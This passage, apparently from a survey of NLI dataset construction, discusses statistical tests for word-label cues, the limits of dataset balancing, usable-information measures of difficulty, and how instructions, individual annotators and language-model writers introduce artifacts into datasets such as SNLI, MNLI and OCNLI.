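With three labels, the same reasoning gives 1 / (3 − 2r). In the sample of 8,500 MNLI pairs from Bowman and colleagues, 88.3% of the occurrences of "no" are in contradictions, which corresponds to an r of about 0.93. The data look as if writers had thrown away 93% of their entailed and neutral drafts containing "no". The MNLI protocol fixes the label before the writer starts, so a writer would replace a discarded draft with another for the same label, but this changes the figure by only about one percentage point.

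Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the outcome, not that people write this way. Writers probably add "no" to make a contradiction more often than they delete it from an entailment, but both habits leave the same proportions in the data.

### Testing a single word

The expected share depends only on r, so collecting more data from the same writers does not dilute a cue. What changes is how certain a researcher can be that the cue is there. Gardner and colleagues measure this with a standard test for proportions:

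z = (p̂ − p0) / √( p0 (1 − p0) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p0 is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for NLI. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z counts how many such deviations separate the observed share from the expected one. For "no" and contradiction in the MNLI sample:

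z = (0.883 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 461) = 0.550 / 0.0220 ≈ 25

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI at a strict significance level, corrected for testing 28,000 words, which gives a threshold of about z = 5. The word "no" far exceeds it. "Nothing" has a higher unsmoothed PMI than "no", but its z is only 8.5 because it is much rarer.

The test also detects weak associations between common words and labels. Its strongest results in SNLI include "for" and "to" with the neutral label, and "there" and "near" with entailment. These words are easy to overlook in a ranking by mutual information. The association of "for" and "to" with neutral would fit the habit of adding a purpose to make a sentence neutral.

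The same writing habit is easier to detect in a larger dataset. Suppose a word occurs 100 times in an 8,500-pair dataset, 40 of them in contradictions. Its z is 1.4, which could easily be chance. In a dataset as large as SNLI, the same habit would produce about 6,500 occurrences and a z of about 11, even though the writers are no more biased. Gardner and colleagues' conclusion that realistic datasets deviate more from the competency assumption as they grow is therefore best read as a claim about detectable deviations. As support, they report that a random 24% of SNLI contains far fewer significant words than the whole. But cutting a dataset to a quarter halves every z, so this would happen however biased the writers were. Detectability still matters in practice, because a model trained on more examples can also learn weaker associations between words and labels.

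A high z is evidence that a word is associated with a label, but a very common word can have a high z even when the association is weak. For this reason, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, exclude very common words such as "the" when they select the words most strongly associated with a label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses a different score that gives less weight to raw frequency, after an ordinary frequency-weighted score ranked "in the" as the top contradiction cue.

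The test also assumes that occurrences are independent, which is not true of elicited data. MNLI's 387 writers produced over 1,100 pairs each on average, so one writer's favourite word can account for many occurrences. This inflates z, but the association for "no" remains strong. Even if its 461 occurrences were equivalent to only 50 independent ones, z would be about 8.

### What the model predicts about extra writers and small edits

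Adding writers should cancel out habits that differ from writer to writer, but it will not cancel out habits they share. Gardner and colleagues say one likely source of shared habits is instructions that prime all writers in the same way.

A second prediction concerns small edits. Some dataset makers take existing examples, ask people to change a few words, and label the results afresh. Gardner and colleagues ask when this would remove a word's leaning. Suppose that, with two labels, 80% of the examples containing a word are positive, and editors leave the word in place while changing something else. The effect depends on how often the edit changes the label:

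- If the label never changes, the word still goes with positive 80% of the time.
- If it changes half the time, the share becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%, and the cue disappears.
- If it always changes, the share becomes 20%, and the word is now an equally strong cue for negative.

Their proof gives two other ways to get unbiased edited data, starting from unbiased data or having editors newly insert the word everywhere it appears, but the second is impractical for real sentences. So the advice is to aim for edits that change the label about half the time. With NLI's three labels, the same arithmetic gives a target of two-thirds, split evenly between the other two labels.

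Gardner and colleagues checked the prediction on edited versions of two datasets. In BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a paragraph, editing changed the label in 43% of the edited examples containing the median word, and almost no word was significantly associated with one label afterward. In IMDb, which has film reviews, every edit changed the label, and words were associated with labels about as much as before. These results fit the theory, but the two tasks differ in other ways, and words like "terrible" are hard to balance in film reviews whatever the editors do.

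The proof also assumes that the chance of a label change does not depend on which words are edited. Editors break this assumption when they insert "not" to create a contradiction. Gardner and colleagues therefore offer the result as a guideline and recommend tracking z and the rate of label changes during data collection. The protocols covered later, in which Bowman and colleagues gave writers pre-filled text boxes, are a partial test for NLI.

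### The limits of balancing

If every leaning word is an artifact, the obvious remedy is to balance the data until no word leans. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can do both too little and too much. To show how it can do too little, they give a training set of four tiny reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
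| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency assumption. But a model can memorise the four word pairs and then wrongly label "not very good" as positive, because it contains "very good". Removing that shortcut requires balancing word pairs too, and the same problem then arises for longer phrases.

Serrano and colleagues found something similar in SNLI. They weighted the training examples to bring the label shares for 3,866 common words as close to even as possible. The average gap between a word's label shares and an even split fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points. But for a random sample of 200 two-word phrases, the average gap from the overall label shares rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points, and models trained on the reweighted data still had strong word biases. The same method failed on MNLI, where the average gap for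 single words rose from only 2.2 points to 8.4. One likely reason is that reweighting cannot create new sentences. If only 13 of SNLI's training examples with "nobody" are not contradictions, against 2,368 that are, then balancing the word means giving those 13 examples, and every odd phrase in them, enormous weight. The result is therefore stronger evidence against repairing a finished dataset than against changing how people write it.

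Too much balancing can also leave a model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example of a label that is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature predicts the label alone, but the two together determine it. Balancing the combinations as well would mean adding a copy of every example with the opposite label. This is less of a problem for NLI if only the hypotheses are balanced. If every hypothesis appeared with three premises, one for each label, no phrase in it could predict the label, but a reader of both sentences could still get every item right. A model might still find a shortcut that combines the two sentences, as the datasets built by Feng and colleagues show.

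Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable. People rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a dataset that balances these away cannot teach them to a model. This objection does apply to NLI, because its labels depend on what a reasonable reader would infer. Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing removes some harmful correlations and can help models generalise, and that a dataset could balance away a general association while keeping it in specific contexts.

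Another criticism is that words can correlate with a label for different reasons. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates this with a toy grammar that generates sentences such as "the pizza isn't great". "Pizza" may correlate with positive sentiment because the reviewers happen to like pizza, but swapping it for "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged. "Great" correlates with positive sentiment because of what it means. That correlation disappears only if negation is common enough to cancel it exactly, for example if it appears in 20% of positive sentences and 80% of negative ones, but then negation itself correlates with negative sentiment. To remove both correlations, exactly half of the positive and half of the negative sentences must contain negation. Ordinary language almost never meets such conditions, so a correlation between a word and a label does not prove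 that the writer was biased. Eisenstein recommends targeting words that predict the label even though changing them would not affect it, and argues that finding them takes knowledge of the task as well as statistics.

Negation can be a label cue in NLI even though models need it to understand the sentence. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Without "not", the contradiction disappears, so any good model has to pay attention to the word. They call such features necessary but not sufficient, in contrast to irrelevant ones such as punctuation. They attribute the association between "not" and contradiction to both the word's meaning and the crowdworkers' habit of negating the premise. The source of the premises can also link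 a word to a label. Serrano and colleagues note that "favorite" would naturally be associated with neutral in SNLI, since a photo caption rarely reveals anyone's preferences.

A z-score cannot separate these causes, but comparing protocols can partly do so. If writers work from the same kind of premises under two protocols, and "no" is less strongly associated with a particular label under one of them, the difference probably comes from the protocol, because the meaning of "no" is the same under both.

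Partial balancing seems to help. Gardner and colleagues found that the SNLI training examples on which a model's confidence in the correct label varied most during training contained many fewer significant words than a random sample of the same size. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used the z-test as a filter. They trained GPT-2, a language model, to generate new NLI pairs, and rejected any pair with a feature strongly associated with its label. The features included words, word pairs, hypothesis length and the predictions of a hypothesis-only classifier. Before they changed the generator's training to discourage such pairs, the filter rejected about 85% of the pairs generated from SNLI, so the generator had evidently reproduced the original writers' habits.

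A BERT model trained on filtered SNLI plus filtered new pairs scored 82.8% on Gururangan and colleagues' hard items, up from 80.3%, but fell from 90.5% to 88.1% on the full test set. Adding the filtered pairs to unfiltered SNLI gave a smaller gain on the hard items (81.8%) without lowering accuracy on the full test set (90.7%). *UNMASK* (2026) keeps a version of the definition. It defines a data artifact as any feature whose presence changes the probability of a label, but treats whether a model relies on that feature as a separate question.

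### Difficulty as a lack of usable information

The competency assumption concerns cues, and a dataset can be free of them and still be easy. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define difficulty in a way that puts both properties on the same scale. They build on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). In classical information theory, encrypting a sentence destroys none of its information about the label, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Since a real model could do nothing with the encrypted text, Xu and colleagues count only the information that a chosen family of models, V, can extract:

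I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y without the input, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains given the input X. Both are measured in bits, as the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best model in the family gives to the correct label. The usable information is the difference between them. With three equally common labels, H_V(Y) is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If the best model gave the correct label a probability of 80% on every item, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.32 bits and the usable information about 1.26 bits. A dataset with less usable information is harder for that family of models.

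To estimate this, researchers train the same model once on the real inputs and once on blank ones, then compare the two versions on held-out data. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with BERT and altered versions of the SNLI input. Their results, in bits, are below. The last column is a simple average over the three labels, which are almost equally common in SNLI.

| What BERT saw | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
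|---|---|---|---|---|
| both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.187 |
| both, with the words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.113 |
| hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.570 |
| only the words that both sentences share | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.297 |
| premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.000 |

Shuffling the words in SNLI only slightly reduces the information BERT can use to predict labels, so most of that usable information comes from which words appear, regardless of their order. For the same model family, MNLI contains less usable information than SNLI, which makes MNLI harder by this definition.

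### Separating the pair from the hypothesis

The premise alone is useless, but that does not mean it contributes nothing. The right question is how much it adds for a model that already has the hypothesis. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a measure for this kind of question while studying the internal representations of language models. Applied to NLI, it is

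I_V(premise → label | hypothesis) = H_V(label | hypothesis) − H_V(label | hypothesis, premise)

On SNLI this comes to 1.015 − 0.398 = 0.617 bits, slightly more than half of the 1.187 bits in the pair. The hypothesis alone supplies the other 0.570 bits. The premise supplies its share only when the model has the hypothesis to compare it with, so comparing the two sentences' separate scores would put the premise 0.570 bits below the hypothesis and wrongly suggest that it was worthless.

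In Feng and colleagues' tests, the hypothesis alone accounted for about two-thirds of BERT's gain in accuracy over always guessing the most common label. Measured in bits, its share is 48%. The shares probably differ because a hypothesis-only model is often right without being confident, and a correct prediction scores higher in bits when the model is more confident.

This split also helps compare protocols. Suppose one protocol produces data with 1.2 bits of information about the label in the premise-hypothesis pair and 0.6 in the hypothesis alone, and another produces data with 0.9 and 0.3. The premise adds 0.6 bits in both datasets, so the second is harder only because its hypotheses contain weaker cues.

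However, the 0.570 bits from the hypothesis may include sensible background knowledge as well as artifacts, and the 0.617 bits that the premise adds may include shortcuts that span both sentences, such as counting shared words. Mislabelled examples also lower the usable information. Ethayarajh and colleagues score each item by taking the log₂ of the probability that the trained model assigns to the correct label and subtracting the log₂ of the probability that the blank-input model assigns to it. Some of SNLI's lowest-scoring items had wrong labels, so a dataset with little usable information may just be noisy.

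The results also depend on the choice of model. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) illustrates that an input can contain plenty of information in a form too complicated for a linear model to use. The amount of training data and the length of training matter too. Four models that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on SNLI had their lowest usable information after ten passes through the data, though their accuracy had barely dropped. This is because overtrained models lose confidence in correct labels before they start choosing wrong ones. Comparisons between protocols are therefore fair only if the datasets are the same size and the researchers stop training at a comparable point.

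## Tracing cues to the instructions and to the writers

If some cues come from the instructions that all writers read, as Gardner and colleagues suggest, recruiting more writers will not remove them. To test this, researchers need to work out which cues come from the instructions and which come from the writers.

### The two dogs in SNLI's instructions

Everyone who wrote for SNLI saw the same example. The caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the instructions gave one sample hypothesis for each label:

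- definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

A note explained that the last one was false because the dogs could not run and sit at the same time.

Gururangan and colleagues noticed that SNLI's cues closely resemble the sample hypotheses in its instructions. The first sample turns the dogs into animals and the field into the outdoors, and it drops the number of dogs. "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words that point most strongly to entailment in SNLI. The second sample adds a purpose, as many neutral hypotheses do. The third, which puts the pets on a couch, may also have influenced writers. In the part of SNLI analysed in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), 81% of the occurrences of "couch" are in contradictions.

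Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the example "likely primed" the writers. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the finished data. Many of the photos show outdoor scenes, and "animal" is the obvious general word for "dog", so writers might have chosen both words without any example. The example also can't explain every cue. The sample contradiction contains no negation, yet "nobody" and "no" are among SNLI's strongest cues for contradiction. The example could partly explain "sleeping". It doesn't contain the word, but its contradiction also names an activity that rules out the one in the caption.

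"Animal" and "outdoors" are not among MNLI's top cues, but Williams and colleagues changed both the premises and the prompts, so either change could explain their absence. A proper test would give similar writers the same captions and vary only the sample sentences.

### Copied patterns in question-answering data

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, ran a test of that kind on two question-answering datasets, as part of a study of 14 language-understanding benchmarks. They use "instruction bias" to mean patterns that writers pick up from the instructions and repeat in the data. Most of the 14 benchmarks ask questions about a passage or common sense. None is an NLI dataset, and Parmar and colleagues name NLI as a task for later work.

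For each benchmark, "Don't Blame the Annotator" (Parmar et al., 2023) searched the examples in the original instructions, typically around eight, for recurring patterns of at least two words. The study merged patterns that had similar meanings or shared most of their words, and called the most frequent one the dominant pattern. It then searched the finished dataset for that pattern, allowing for some synonyms.

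On average, the dominant pattern covered about 73% of the instruction examples and 61% of the collected items. In DROP, which tests arithmetic over a paragraph, 70% of the instruction examples and 62.5% of the questions in the dataset ask "how many" yards, points, touchdowns or the like. In Quoref, which tests the ability to work out who or what a phrase refers to, four of the 11 instruction examples ask for a name with wording such as "What is the name", compared with 57% to 60% of the questions in the dataset.

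Some of these matches are weak evidence. The dominant pattern for MultiRC is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did". It appears in one out of seven instruction examples and about 40% of the questions. English speakers often begin questions that way, so the writers probably did not need an example to do it.

Parmar and colleagues reply that the patterns differ between datasets with similar tasks, and that each dataset's pattern matches its own instructions. For instance, QASC and HotpotQA both have questions that require combining several facts, but their dominant patterns differ.

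Their better evidence comes from comparing questions that people wrote with and without examples in the instructions, for Quoref and for MC-TACO, a dataset about the timing of events. In both datasets, the dominant pattern was substantially less frequent when the instructions had no examples. This supports the idea that examples influence what people write, at least for questions.

Next, they measured how the patterns affect scores on seven of the benchmarks, using two sizes of the pretrained language model T5 and a specialised model for DROP. When they trained the smaller models only on items with the dominant pattern, the average F1 score was 55.9 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. With the full training set, the scores were closer, at 56.4 and 52.4. In DROP, the score on items without the pattern rose from 31.8 to 78.9 once the model had trained on such items,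 so those questions were unfamiliar to the model trained only on the pattern and not especially hard.

With full training, the larger T5 scored 54.8 on items with the pattern and 53.4 on those without, but that average leaves out DROP. On the six datasets with results for both models, the gap was 5.2 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger one. Parmar and colleagues conclude that instruction bias leads researchers to overestimate how well models perform. The overestimate seems modest for models trained on all the data, but it varies a lot. On ROPES, another reading-comprehension dataset, the smaller model did 11 points worse on items without the pattern, while the larger model did 5 points better on them.

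Copying from the instructions could be more serious for NLI than for question writing. If people copy the opening of a sample question, the dataset covers a narrower range of questions, but the opening does not usually give away the answer. SNLI's instructions pair each sample sentence with one label, so a writer who borrows "outdoors" or "to catch a stick" will tend to use it for that label, and the borrowed words become a cue to it.

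Giving more examples does not necessarily help. The instructions for ClariQ, a dataset of clarifying questions, had 18 examples, but 72% of them followed one pattern, and so did more than 85% of the collected data. Parmar and colleagues recommend making the examples more varied, for instance by showing each writer a different random selection from a growing pool.

### The habits of individual writers

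Cues may also come from the personal habits of a few very productive writers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this using BERT on MNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), whose questions annotators had also written for the purpose.

| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
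|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share written by the five most productive | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |

In the first experiment, Geva and colleagues added a code identifying the writer to the start of each example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12). The gain on MNLI was only 1.6 points, but the dataset is so large that even this small gain is almost certainly not chance (p < 0.000001).

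In MNLI, the code identifying the writer gives almost no information about the label by itself, because every writer produced one hypothesis per label for each premise. It can help only in combination with the text. For example, one writer might use "not" almost exclusively in contradictions while another uses it more evenly. Geva and colleagues did not examine which habits made the code useful.

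The second experiment tested whether BERT could identify the writer from the text. For each dataset, it chose between the five most productive writers and "other". Its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, and it scored 0.8 for OpenBookQA's most productive writer. On MNLI, every score was below 0.5. Geva and colleagues describe the model as struggling there, though a score close to 0.5 would still be far better than guessing. MNLI's most productive writer wrote only 9.6% of the examples, so a model that always named that writer would have an F1 of about 0.18.

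The third experiment is the most relevant to how well models generalise. Geva and colleagues trained BERT on examples from all writers except one prolific writer or a group of five less productive ones, tested it on the excluded writers' examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups. On MNLI, the ten differences ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 4.6 and averaged almost zero.

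A model's accuracy may drop on a new writer's examples because it has not learned that writer's habits or because the examples are hard. To separate these explanations, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of each left-out prolific writer's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the examples were simply hard, seeing a few of them should not help much. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering datasets but barely changed on MNLI. Geva and colleagues concluded that writer bias was evident in the question-answering datasets, and that the variation in accuracy across MNLI writers mostly reflected how difficult their examples were. They suggest that MNLI is more robust because it is much larger and relies less on a few people.

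MNLI still contains cues, since hypothesis-only classifiers do well on it. The experiment only shows whether a new writer differs from the writers in the training set. If nearly everyone uses "no" to write contradictions, a model trained on some of the writers will do just as well on the others. MNLI's cues therefore seem to be mostly shared habits, which adding writers doesn't remove. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets, which would give a fairer score on a dataset like OpenBookQA but would do little about the "no" cue in MNLI.

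Writers also share assumptions about people. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) used PMI to find the words that SNLI's writers associated with terms for gender, race and age, and found evidence of stereotypes. Proebsting and Poliak repeated the analysis on part of SNLI, ignoring hypothesis words that were already in the premise, so that the remaining associations came from the writers, not the captions. "Woman" was associated with "mascara", "makeup" and "knitting", and "men" with "compete" and "suits". Some other associations on their lists, including all ten for "man", were not statistically significant. SNLI's example of two dogs doesn't suggest any of these associations, so they must have come from the writers.

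### Giving SNLI's instructions to language models

Researchers can also study SNLI's instructions by giving them to language models, which removes the per-sentence pay and the incentive to hurry that the human writers had. If the models' hypotheses contain similar cues, payment cannot be the only cause.

Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions, including the example of the two dogs, to GPT-4 and two open-weight models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Mistral 7B. They changed the instructions only to request machine-readable output. Each model wrote three hypotheses for each of about 44,500 SNLI training captions, plus a smaller set for evaluation.

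To check the labels, Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each source. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of SNLI's, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's. Entailment caused the most disagreement for every source. They left out a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

They then trained a BERT hypothesis-only classifier on each dataset and tested it on all four. Chance accuracy is about a third.

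| Trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The classifier scored between 86% and 96% when trained and tested on the same language model's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI. The language models' hypotheses therefore revealed the label much more often than the human-written ones. GPT-4 had the most accurate labels and also the strongest cues, so checking the labels would not have exposed the problem.

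The top row shows a more surprising result. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new human-written ones (72%). GPT-4 seems to use many of the same recipes as SNLI's writers, but more consistently.

Individual writers' habits also produce cues. If we treat each language model as one very productive writer, the other cells in the table resemble Geva and colleagues' test on unseen writers. Accuracy on Mistral's hypotheses falls from 86% to 70% or less when the classifier is trained on another source. Some cues therefore appear in all the models' hypotheses, while others are specific to one model.

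Hypotheses written by the language models are also far more repetitive than those written by people. In the training set GPT-4 wrote, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions. If each occurrence is in a different hypothesis, about a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain the word. In SNLI, the most common of the top contradiction cues appears in only 3.2% of contradictions. A Naive Bayes classifier limited to the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each language model's hypotheses but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

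Part of the reason may be that Proebsting and Poliak sent each caption as a separate request, so GPT-4 could not see that it had already written "swimming in a pool" thousands of times. A person can remember what they wrote for the previous caption, and so can follow SNLI's rule against reusing sentences. Proebsting and Poliak also point out that SNLI had many writers, while each of their datasets came from a single model.

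### Words copied from the prompt

Some of the language models' cues come directly from the example of the two dogs. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, notes such words for all three models. The table below shows which words from each sample sentence are among the ten most frequent giveaways for that label in each dataset. A giveaway is a word that appears with one label at least 80% of the time, and the figures show how often it does.

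| Sample sentence in the instructions | SNLI | Llama | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are animals outdoors." (entailment) | none | outdoors 93% | There 99%, outdoors 87% | outdoors 97%, There 86% |
| "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." (neutral) | none | catch 95% | none | to 85% |
| "The pets are sitting on a couch." (contradiction) | couch 81% | none | The 81%, sitting 83%, couch 91% | none |

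Mistral copied the most. The word "There" occurs 16,707 times in its hypotheses, almost always in entailments, so more than a third of its entailments may contain it. Language models tend to repeat features of the examples in their prompts, and Proebsting and Poliak suggest this is why "There" became a cue.

Some of the overlap is probably coincidence. "To" and "The" are common words, and "to" naturally introduces a purpose whether or not the prompt contains one. Proebsting and Poliak trace Llama's strongest neutral cue, "Someone", to the sample neutral sentence, but that sentence begins with "Some puppies". They also used only one prompt. Testing whether the cues change with the sample sentences would show more clearly how much the samples matter.

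SNLI's column has only one entry because few of its words pass the 80% threshold. "Outdoors" is a strong cue for entailment in SNLI by PMI. The example seems to have influenced people less than it influenced the models, or at least people seem to have copied its wording less.

### Had the models already seen SNLI?

SNLI had been freely available for eight years when these models came out in 2023, so their training data may have included it. If so, their cues might come from memorized human data rather than from the instructions.

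Proebsting and Poliak used Jaccard similarity to compare each generated hypothesis with the human one for the same caption and label. This measure divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words across the two. For a caption about two women hiking, a person wrote "There are two women outdoors" and GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors". These share two of six distinct words, a similarity of 0.33. The averages were lower, between 0.19 and 0.22, so the models were not copying SNLI word for word.

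Reviewers objected that a model could paraphrase a sentence it had memorised. Proebsting and Poliak then read thousands of examples and judged that the content was different too. They had also hoped to test for contamination by using models with public training data, such as OLMo, but those models could not write accurate entailments.

This check makes it unlikely that the models were reproducing particular hypotheses from memory. It doesn't rule out that they had learned SNLI's general style, for example that an entailment often says people are outdoors, and applied it to each caption in new words. That would explain why a classifier trained on SNLI does so well on GPT-4's hypotheses. But the classifier could also do well because GPT-4 was given the same example as SNLI's writers, or because any writer who wants a safe entailment is likely to choose a more general word.

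SNLI can't be the source of every cue, because "swimming" and "pool", GPT-4's two most frequent cues for contradiction, aren't on the lists of SNLI's strongest cues. Using captions written after the models' training cutoff would remove most of the risk of memorised hypotheses, but not of a memorised style.

### Newer models and attempts to control the cues

The models in this experiment are three years old and much weaker than current ones, so the range of 86% to 96% may not hold today. Some newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested an MNLI-trained classifier on machine-written hypotheses, and it did at least as well on them as other researchers' hypothesis-only classifiers have done on MNLI itself.

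Chomphooyod and colleagues found similar habits in GPT-5.2 when they built SEA-NLI. In a pilot, neutral hypotheses often contained hedges such as "might", "may", "perhaps" and "likely", and these words became cues. Mistral had done the same when given SNLI's instructions, and 98% of the occurrences of each of "may" and "could" in its data are in neutral hypotheses. This habit is easy to fall into because "might be true" is more or less the definition of neutral. The hedge is unnecessary, since the statement would be just as neutral without it.

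Chomphooyod and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to avoid hedges and several other known cues, but only about 2% of its output passed the first round of filtering. Most of the pairs were therefore easy, though the remaining cues may not be the reason, because one of the filters, DeBERTa, uses both the premise and the hypothesis. The 86% to 96% that Proebsting and Poliak measured came from classifiers trained on hypotheses alone, and there is no comparable figure for the new hypotheses.

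Altinok (2025), in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, took a different approach for a set of Turkish benchmarks. One of them, TrMNLI, is a Turkish counterpart to MNLI with about 202,000 pairs. The premises come from Turkish texts such as folk tales, product complaints and travel blogs. Snowflake Arctic, a language model, wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, using three styles of prompt:

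- one that focuses on facts, such as which city is the capital of Turkey
- one that asks for variation in wording and grammar
- one that leaves the style open

Human annotators discarded ungrammatical or unnatural sentences and corrected wrong labels, but did not rewrite the content. Altinok also balanced word overlap across the labels and capped the number of contradictions with explicit negation.

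Using several prompts should in theory spread out any wording that the model copies from one of them, but it is unclear whether this worked. Some of the variations in Altinok's examples go with a single label. The paraphrases and summaries are entailments, the example with unrelated added details is neutral, and the example with negation is a contradiction. SNLI's writers used the same strategies. If the model followed this pattern throughout, the styles would make the wording more varied, but the strategies would still be tied to the labels.

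The closest thing to a measurement of the cap's effect is Altinok's count of negated verbs. They make up between 3% and 6% of verbs in TrMNLI and in TrRTE, a smaller Turkish inference dataset, compared with almost 12% across all the benchmarks. This suggests that negation is fairly rare, but the count does not separate the labels, and even a rare negation could be a strong cue if it nearly always appears in contradictions. Training a hypothesis-only classifier on the data with and without the cap would check this, but Altinok's main evaluation tests models on both sentences.

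BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, scored higher on TrMNLI than BERT did on the English MNLI. On genres that were in the training set, BERTurk scored 87.9% and BERT 84.6%. On genres that were not, they scored 90.8% and 83.7%. It is odd for a model to do better on unfamiliar genres. Snowflake Arctic may have left the same cues in every genre, so BERTurk could use them anywhere. The unfamiliar genres might also be easier, or their labels cleaner.

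The gap is larger for TrRTE, where people wrote the hypotheses. BERTurk scored 92.2%, compared with 67.8% for BERT on the English RTE data, a dataset of about the same size. Altinok attributes this to better-designed data with clearer labels, and notes that the TrRTE protocol also limited negation and balanced word overlap. That may be right, but strong cues would also produce a high score from only 3,780 training pairs. A hypothesis-only classifier would help distinguish these explanations.

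## Asking for three hypotheses per label instead of one

If most cues come from habits that writers share, recruiting more writers will not remove them. When Hu and colleagues built OCNLI, a Chinese dataset, they instead asked each writer for more hypotheses. For most of the dataset, writers produced up to three hypotheses per label for each premise, whereas SNLI and MNLI asked for one. Hu and colleagues call this multi-hypothesis elicitation.

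Hu and colleagues reasoned that a writer who has already contradicted a premise by negating it has to think of something else for the next contradiction. They therefore called each writer's first hypothesis for a label "easy", the second "medium" and the third "hard". These names assume that later hypotheses are harder, which fits some pairs better than others. For a premise saying that today is Saturday, the third contradiction is "It was Sunday yesterday", which takes a small step of reasoning about the calendar. For another premise, in which a speaker offers someone a place to stay "in my old house", the third contradiction is simply "I don't have a house".

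### Four versions of the writing task

The premises came from five genres: government reports, news, novels, a television talk show and telephone calls. The 145 student writers produced hypotheses under four conditions:

- Single asked for one hypothesis per label, as in MNLI.
- Multi asked for three hypotheses per label.
- MultiEncourage also asked for three, and offered a bonus for making inferences in diverse ways and for writing contradictions without negators, meaning words such as "no" and "not".
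- MultiConstraint asked for three but allowed a negator in only one of the three contradictions. Writers who broke the rule earned less. The instructions also gave extra examples of contradictions without negators.

Hu and colleagues added the last two conditions after noticing that Multi seemed to produce more cues than Single.

Writers did not always produce a third hypothesis. Multi has 4,836 first hypotheses but only 2,871 third ones, so the third hypothesis is missing about 40% of the time. Under MultiConstraint it is missing only 23% of the time, which is surprising if the extra rule made writing harder. Third hypotheses probably come more often from premises that were easier to write about, so comparing first and third hypotheses partly means comparing different premises.

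### How much each change lowered accuracy

Some of the writers then relabelled a sample of pairs from each condition, adding four labels to each pair's original one, and these samples served as the test data. All of Single and Multi had gone into OCNLI's training set, so a model trained on OCNLI could not be tested fairly on all four conditions. Hu and colleagues instead trained Chinese versions of BERT and RoBERTa on XNLI, a multilingual dataset whose Chinese training set is a machine translation of MNLI.

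| | Single | Multi | MultiEncourage | MultiConstraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs written | 11,986 | 12,328 | 16,584 | 15,627 |
| Pairs relabelled | 1,919 | 1,994 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| BERT accuracy | 77.3% | 73.6% | 68.6% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa accuracy | 78.9% | 77.3% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Individual label matches gold label | 88.1% | 88.9% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| All five votes agree | 62.1% | 63.5% | 57.2% | 57.6% |

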